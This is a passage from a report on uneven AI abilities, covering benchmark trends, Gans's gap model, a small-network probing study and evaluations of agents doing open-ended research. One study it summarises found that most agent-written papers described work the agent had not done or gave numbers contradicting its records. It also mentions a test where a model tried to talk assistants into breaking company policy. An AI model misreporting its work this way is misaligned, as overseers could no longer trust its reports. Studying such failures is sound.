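| Compute multiplier | 2023 to December 2025 | 14 months | 1.8 |
| Compute multiplier | Since December 2025 | 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0) | 16 |
| Final score relative to the expert's | 2023 to 2026 | 14.6 months | 1.8 |

The final score sets the naive solution at 0 and the expert's solution at 1, and does not account for how long the model took. Final scores grew by about 15% every three months, slightly more slowly than doubling every year, and this growth did not speed up. Diminishing returns could explain much of the recent difference in growth between the two measures. If scores grew with the fifth root of computing time, doubling the time would also raise them by about 15%, so a model with a 15% better score would look twice as efficient. This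 explanation is incomplete, because the two measures grew at nearly the same rate before December 2025.

Models can therefore be better than experts at choosing experiments and worse than researchers at judging proposals, although both are considered part of research judgment. In TasteVal, someone has already chosen the problem, and every experiment produces a number that shows whether the last idea helped. Jaffe and Sherburn intentionally made the problems easy to verify, with quick feedback. When a model designs an evaluation, it has to choose what to measure, and whether it chose well may become clear only after other people have used the result. METR made the same distinction in September, when it called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks" (METR, 2026). It based this assessment mainly on the model's performance at speeding up the training of a small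 language model and on information from Anthropic.

The tests also had different standards for success. In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 had to use less computing time than a few recruited experts, but when it designed evaluations, it had to satisfy METR's own staff. Some of the apparent weakness at open-ended work may come from that stricter standard. A fairer comparison would keep the problems the same and change only the feedback, for example by repeating TasteVal with the scores hidden from both models and people until the end. If the models then fell behind the experts, the difference would have to come from the missing feedback.

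### Unevenness between fields, tasks and attempts

Reports of jaggedness often mix up three kinds of variation. A model may do well in one field and badly in another, as METR's short horizons for computer use showed in 2025. It may succeed at one task and fail at a very similar one. Or it may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail at the same task on another. The next table shows three imaginary models that each succeed half the time overall.

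| Where the model is uneven | Law, task 1 | Law, task 2 | Finance, task 1 | Finance, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between fields | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Between similar tasks | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Between attempts | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A firm would need to manage each of these models differently. It could use the one that is uneven between fields for all its legal work and none of its finance. It could run every task several times on the one that varies between attempts, if someone could recognise a good result. Variation between similar tasks is the hardest to handle, because past successes do little to help predict the next failure and trying again does not help. The consultants faced this problem in 2023, when GPT-4 was useful for one business assignment and misleading on another.

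Repeated attempts make it possible to separate the last two kinds. If p is a model's success rate on a particular task, the total variation in its results splits into two parts:

average p × (1 − average p) = variance of p between tasks + average of p × (1 − p).

GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of METR's tasks near its time horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, the total variance in its results is 0.25, of which 0.167 is between tasks and 0.083 is between attempts at the same task. About two thirds of the variance therefore came from differences between tasks, even though all the tasks took people a similar time.

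Differences between fields can be small by comparison. In the workers' ratings, the highest and lowest occupational groups were only 19 percentage points apart. Even if every occupation had been at one of those two extremes, differences between occupations would account for less than 4% of the total variation. The rest comes from differences between tasks, models, raters and individual answers, and a study with one rating per answer cannot separate these sources.

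Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) looked for unevenness at several levels in how models generate scientific ideas, but had the same difficulty. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, they asked 30 versions of older models to answer 155 open-ended questions, such as how to detect a new force of nature. Each model kept proposing ideas until other AI models judged one to be incoherent or too similar to an earlier one. Its score was the number of acceptable ideas.

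The researchers found that models' performance varied between fields. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on questions about condensed matter physics but less well on nanoscience, while a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was strongest in neuroscience and weaker in fundamental physics. The differences between questions were even larger. The best models produced very few ideas on some questions and a great many on others, while weak models produced few on all of them. Models' scores for scientific ideas had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores for general creativity, so one score accounted for about 58% of the variation in the other.

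Mathur and colleagues interpret this wider range as a sign that stronger models are more jagged, but the scoring rule could produce much of it by chance. Suppose a model has the same probability of producing another acceptable idea each time, whatever the question. The standard deviation across questions would then be about the same as the average, so it would be about 18 for a model that averages 18 ideas and about 35 for one that averages 35. The stronger model would show a much wider range even if every question were equally hard for it. With about 26 questions in each of the six fields, a field average of 35 ideas would also have a standard error of about 7, enough to produce some of the differences between fields.

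Asking each model the same question many times would show how much of the range is due to chance. The study would also need answers from scientists. Without them, a low score on nanoscience shows that a model had fewer ideas in that field, but not whether people also find those questions harder.

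## Why abilities are uneven and whether the gaps are closing

Researchers have proposed several causes of uneven ability. Some tasks are easier to check than others, training covers some subjects far more heavily, models often lack background or memory that a person would have, and the human abilities used for comparison are also uneven. A single failure can have more than one cause.

### Checking, memory and the human standard

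Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result. In the talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, contrasted programming and mathematics with planning children's summer holidays. A parent has to fit together camp dates, reviews and the plans of the children's friends. This is not intellectually demanding, but a program can't easily score the finished plan. Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up mainly in programming and mathematics fits this explanation. But the finding does not isolate the cause, because those fields also have huge amounts of training text, and AI companies have strong commercial reasons to invest in them.

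AI agents can struggle even when they can check whether their ideas work. In a test called InnovationEval, agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen, and they could measure any improvement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test covered a single invention, but it suggests that automatic checking helps less when good ideas are rare.

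Other failures come from missing information. Programming suits language models partly because a program is text, which a user can paste into the model's input. Toner compared this with the work of a colleague who manages research finances at the university. The colleague has to use several awkward websites, recognise which guidance is out of date, and know whom to call when something goes wrong. Much of that knowledge exists only in people's heads and working relationships.

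ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, shows how much memory can matter. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, so they have to learn by experimenting. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing problems in mathematics but did badly at these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes settings that let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense its record as it grew. With both switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The model itself had not changed, so poor memory must have caused much of the failure.

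Mollick (2025), in *The Shape of AI*, ties jaggedness to people's intuitions about difficulty, so it also depends partly on whose intuitions they are. Coey, in *On Jaggedness*, points out that people are jagged relative to one another. It is unsurprising, for example, that a surgeon cannot repair a tap. Coey worries that AI may be uneven in an alien way that institutions are not built to handle. A medical exam, for instance, tests some abilities, and institutions assume that anyone who passes has many others.

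The choice of standard can explain why a failure is surprising, but not why it happens. It also cannot explain why a model answers a question correctly and then fails when the wording changes slightly, since both versions are about equally hard for people.

### Gans's model of hidden gaps

The economist Joshua Gans built a mathematical account of such failures in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026). It places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the right answer at scattered points and has to estimate the rest from the nearest points on either side. Gans assumes that the right answers follow a random walk along the line, so even neighbouring tasks can have quite different answers. For a task at x between known points a and b, the expected squared error is

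error = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a).

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. It averages X/6 over a gap of length X, so longer gaps are less reliable.

Longer gaps also contain more tasks. Suppose that half the gaps have a length of 2 and half a length of 8. The average gap is 5, but 80% of tasks fall in the long gaps, so the average task lies in a gap of

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8.

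Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Because of it, a benchmark with one question per gap would make the AI look more reliable than its users find it. If the known points are scattered completely at random, with an average of λ points per unit of length, users encounter an average error of 1/(3λ), twice what such a benchmark would show.

Gans treats scaling, meaning larger models and more data, as an increase in λ. Doubling λ might turn gaps of 2 and 8 into gaps of 1 and 4. All the errors halve, but 80% of tasks still fall in the longer gap. Gans concludes that scaling makes an AI more reliable on average without making it more even in relative terms.

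A user with a fixed tolerance for error would still see failures become rare. If the average error equals the most the user can tolerate, Gans's formulas imply that the error exceeds that limit on about 38% of tasks. Doubling λ reduces that share to 12%, and doubling it again reduces it to 1%. The model therefore predicts that performance will stay uneven even as failures become rare, as long as coverage improves at the same rate everywhere. Gans notes that real coverage varies by subject, which could leave some areas hard for a long time.

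Developers can also fill the longest gaps deliberately, for example by collecting data on neglected subjects. Perfectly even spacing would halve the average error without adding any points. In the model, filling gaps deliberately becomes more valuable relative to general scaling as coverage improves.

Users benefit greatly from knowing where the gaps are. When the average error is exactly at the limit, someone who relies on the AI for everything gains nothing overall. Someone who could see the likely error in advance would use it only for the 62% of tasks within the limit, and would get about a third of the benefit of a perfect AI. In practice, people have to learn from experience where an AI is reliable. Gans derives an upper bound on how fast they can learn this, and finds that learning is slow when tasks differ in many ways or reliability changes sharply between similar tasks. In those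 cases, success with one contract doesn't reliably predict success with the next.

Gans assumed uneven coverage and worked out its consequences, so the model is not evidence that thin training data cause real failures. It also leaves out reinforcement learning.

### A controlled study of small networks

Researchers rarely know which intermediate results a large model needs for a task, or whether it has learned to compute them. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) avoids this difficulty by using an invented game simple enough that every correct answer can be calculated.

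In each round, the network receives four weights, each in one of five slots. The lower layer of the task is to add up the weights in each slot. The upper layer is to predict whether slot 1 will have a low, middling or high total in the next round. A high total in slot 1 turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and a middling one leaves it unchanged. When the switch is off, the next total is low with probability 1/2 and high with probability 1/4. When it is on, those probabilities swap. A good predictor needs slot 1's total and a memory of whether the switch is on, but can ignore the other four slots.

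Tsiokos trained small networks on the prediction alone, then used probes to test what the networks had learned about the totals. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to recover a quantity from a network's internal activity. After training, the probes' success rate rose from 26–37% to 97–98% for slot 1's total but fell from 24–37% to 5–10% for the other slots. A more flexible probe showed a smaller fall, from about 60% to 38%, so some of that information probably remained in a form that was harder to read. In a version of the game that required all five totals, probes recovered all of them 88–95% of the time. The networks had learned the lower layer unevenly, apparently according to what the upper layer required.

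The networks' average prediction error was tiny, but on specially built sequences their probabilities could be off by about 0.25. The probabilities for the switch's two positions differ by the same amount, so the worst predictions were as bad as if the network had the switch in the wrong position. In a later version, Tsiokos checked all 24,435 combinations of totals. The three networks got 58, 328 and 87 of them wrong. At least 88% of each network's errors were next to the cutoffs between low, middling and high, in a band that held only 4% of the combinations.

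Several experiments changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Feeding the network's own estimates of the totals into its prediction | 2.8 to 17 times fewer misreads |
| Supplying the exact totals with a separate input for each possible value | 0 to 2 misreads |
| Supplying the same exact totals as ordinary numbers | 10 to 317 misreads |
| Giving a network that added perfectly one more training step, on prediction alone | Errors in its addition |

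The networks in each comparison had the same training data, so gaps in that data cannot explain the differences. Even when the data contains the right information, a network can fail to use it, receive it in an awkward form, or lose it in later training.

These problems explain only part of the failures. Tsiokos diagnosed 162 selected sequences and found 42 with errors above the limit. Twenty of these coincided with a misread of the current round, three involved carrying the switch forward, and 19 had no identified cause. Some networks also failed the study's tests even when they received exact totals.

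The networks had about 40,000 parameters, while large language models have billions, and Tsiokos trained only three networks per condition on one family of invented tasks. A language model learns so many tasks at once that most intermediate results are useful for at least one of them, so it may neglect far fewer results. The study is good evidence that jaggedness can arise without gaps in the training data, but it cannot show how much of the jaggedness in large models arises this way, which Tsiokos leaves for others to test.

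### Former weak spots

Several well-known weaknesses have largely disappeared. SimpleBench tests common sense with questions such as one about ice cubes left in a frying pan for three minutes. Advanced high-school students score about 75%. OpenAI's o1 scored about half that, although it could do graduate-level mathematics. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) reports that the best models were roughly at the human level by March 2026.

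The ARC-AGI visual puzzles have a similar history. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41% on the original set, and Gemini 3.1 Pro later scored nearly 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in an annual contest on the harder ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. The odds of solving a puzzle grew 33-fold, or about five doublings. However, contest entries are built for these puzzles, so their scores show that AI can solve them but not that every general-purpose model can.

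ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with a standard set-up that lets a model carry forward notes of its choice. EconoTimes reported that the same model scored 99.9% with a different set-up, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter. So whether this gap had closed by the autumn depends on whether the set-up counts as part of the AI.

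Famous failures are a biased sample because companies have an incentive to fix embarrassing mistakes. Kirgis also warned that models can be optimised for such tests in ways that do not carry over to other tasks. These effects make gaps seem to close faster than they do. New benchmarks have the opposite bias, because researchers design them around tasks that current models still fail. Following a random sample of tasks, chosen in advance, would avoid both problems.

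Kirgis also listed weaknesses that remained in March. GPT-5.4 found specific passages 97.3% of the time in short inputs but only 36.6% in the longest ones. Claude Opus 4.6 set up a game of tic-tac-toe on an online whiteboard but lost. Consistency across repeated attempts had improved more slowly than accuracy.

More capable models also tended to have higher hallucination rates, defined as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or declined to answer. This rate can rise even as wrong answers become less common. Suppose that out of 100 questions, an older model gets 40 right, answers 30 wrongly and declines 30, while a newer one gets 60 right, answers 24 wrongly and declines 16. The hallucination rate is 50% for the older model (30 of 60) and 60% for the newer one (24 of 40).

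### The gap between checkable and open-ended research

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is an August experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* In what they call a shadow evaluation, the researchers gave agents the central questions of two AI papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the findings.

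For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. It completed all the engineering without help, but its papers received overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent proposed promising directions, then dismissed them after testing on small or artificial datasets. It gave up its most ambitious goals within ten hours and left more than half of its model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the authors later criticised, but the agent responded mostly by adding caveats.

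The contrast between engineering and judgment within a single project fits the idea that checkable work is easier for AI. But the experiment covered only two papers. The graders knew AI had written the submissions and might have preferred their own methods. The experiment also had no human comparison. The original authors spent months on their questions, so the scores do not show how well another researcher would have done in six days.

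Some experts thought a more tightly controlled scaffold would fix part of the problem, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese-language article from Nature Portfolio. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures, so a fault in one particular scaffold is a less likely explanation. Still, the ARC-AGI-3 results show that changing the set-up can sometimes remove most of an apparent weakness.

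Larger studies also found problems with open-ended research. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) had nine agents write 15 papers each, following up on scientists' work in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. The scientists supplied unpublished research directions and the conditions a good paper had to meet. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

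A twelve-week study summarised by Torres (2026) in *No. 036*, a newsletter on AI in science, had more favourable results. Agents in 35 human-run laboratories produced 936 studies, which raters scored above recent human papers for rigour but below them for novelty and significance. The raters did not know which studies were by agents, so bias against AI authors cannot explain the low marks for novelty. The high marks for rigour do not necessarily contradict Welleck's findings, because a paper can read well even if its numbers do not match the underlying records.

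All these studies show a gap in 2026, but none shows that it is growing. METR has found improvement on hard-to-score work too, so if the gap is widening, it is because AI is improving faster on checkable tasks. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly with newer models, which should eventually provide the missing growth rate.

### Whether unevenness will last

Toner expects jaggedness to persist, for reasons beyond automatic checking and missing context. Some users of AI, such as armies and public websites, face opponents who are trying to make it fail, while a scientist in a laboratory does not. Physical work also lags, and many jobs that look purely mental depend on it. An event planner can do much of the work online but still benefits from walking around the venue. Toner does not rule out AI surpassing people at almost everything in the long run, but she argues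 that the order in which abilities arrive, and the time between them, will matter a great deal along the way.

Some of these weaknesses may be shrinking. In Kirgis's simulated customer-service test, a language model tried to persuade AI assistants to break company policy. It easily fooled earlier models but never fooled the four newest. Human attackers are more inventive, so this is only modest evidence against Toner's point about opponents.

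Mollick's essay gives a broader reply, using the historian Thomas Hughes's idea of a "reverse salient", a single problem that holds back a whole system. Solving it can improve many abilities at once. Memory in ARC-AGI-3 worked somewhat like this, since two settings tripled a model's score across the games. A lack of research judgment could be a similar bottleneck, or it could be several problems that need separate solutions.

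Others expect AI to automate AI research and then remove its own remaining weaknesses. The team behind the shadow evaluations doubted this in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, where it also acknowledged being known for a particular position in the debate. It cited Amdahl's law, a rule about how far speeding up one part of a process speeds up the whole:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

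Here s is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and k is how many times faster that part becomes. If AI makes half of the work 100 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes only about twice as fast. The limit rises if the slow part, open-ended research, also speeds up.

Employers could also make the gaps matter less without closing them. Coey expects strong economic incentives to reorganise jobs into tidier, more separable tasks that suit AI. A company might then automate much of its work even if the model's abilities remained as uneven as before.

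AI models can improve on tasks they do poorly while the gap between their performance on checkable and open-ended work widens, because the two trends involve different tasks. The table shows hypothetical success rates for one model and two possible successors.

| | Older model | Newer model, slow open-ended progress | Newer model, fast open-ended progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable task, already strong | 80% | 98% | 98% |
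| Checkable task, former weak spot | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Open-ended task | 5% | 15% | 40% |
| Gap between the two checkable tasks | 60 points | 8 points | 8 points |
| Gap between the former weak spot and the open-ended task | 15 points | 75 points | 50 points |
| Standard deviation of the three rates | 32 points | 37 points | 26 points |

In both scenarios, the old weak spot nearly disappears, and the open-ended task falls further behind the task that used to be weak. Overall unevenness rises in one scenario and falls in the other, depending on how quickly the open-ended task improves. As with the jaggedness index, whether unevenness rises or falls also depends on the mix of tasks.

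Gaps between percentage scores eventually appear to narrow, because scores on checkable tasks reach their maximum first, while other scores can still rise. A measure with no maximum, such as the length or difficulty of the work a model can complete, could show the same gap still growing.
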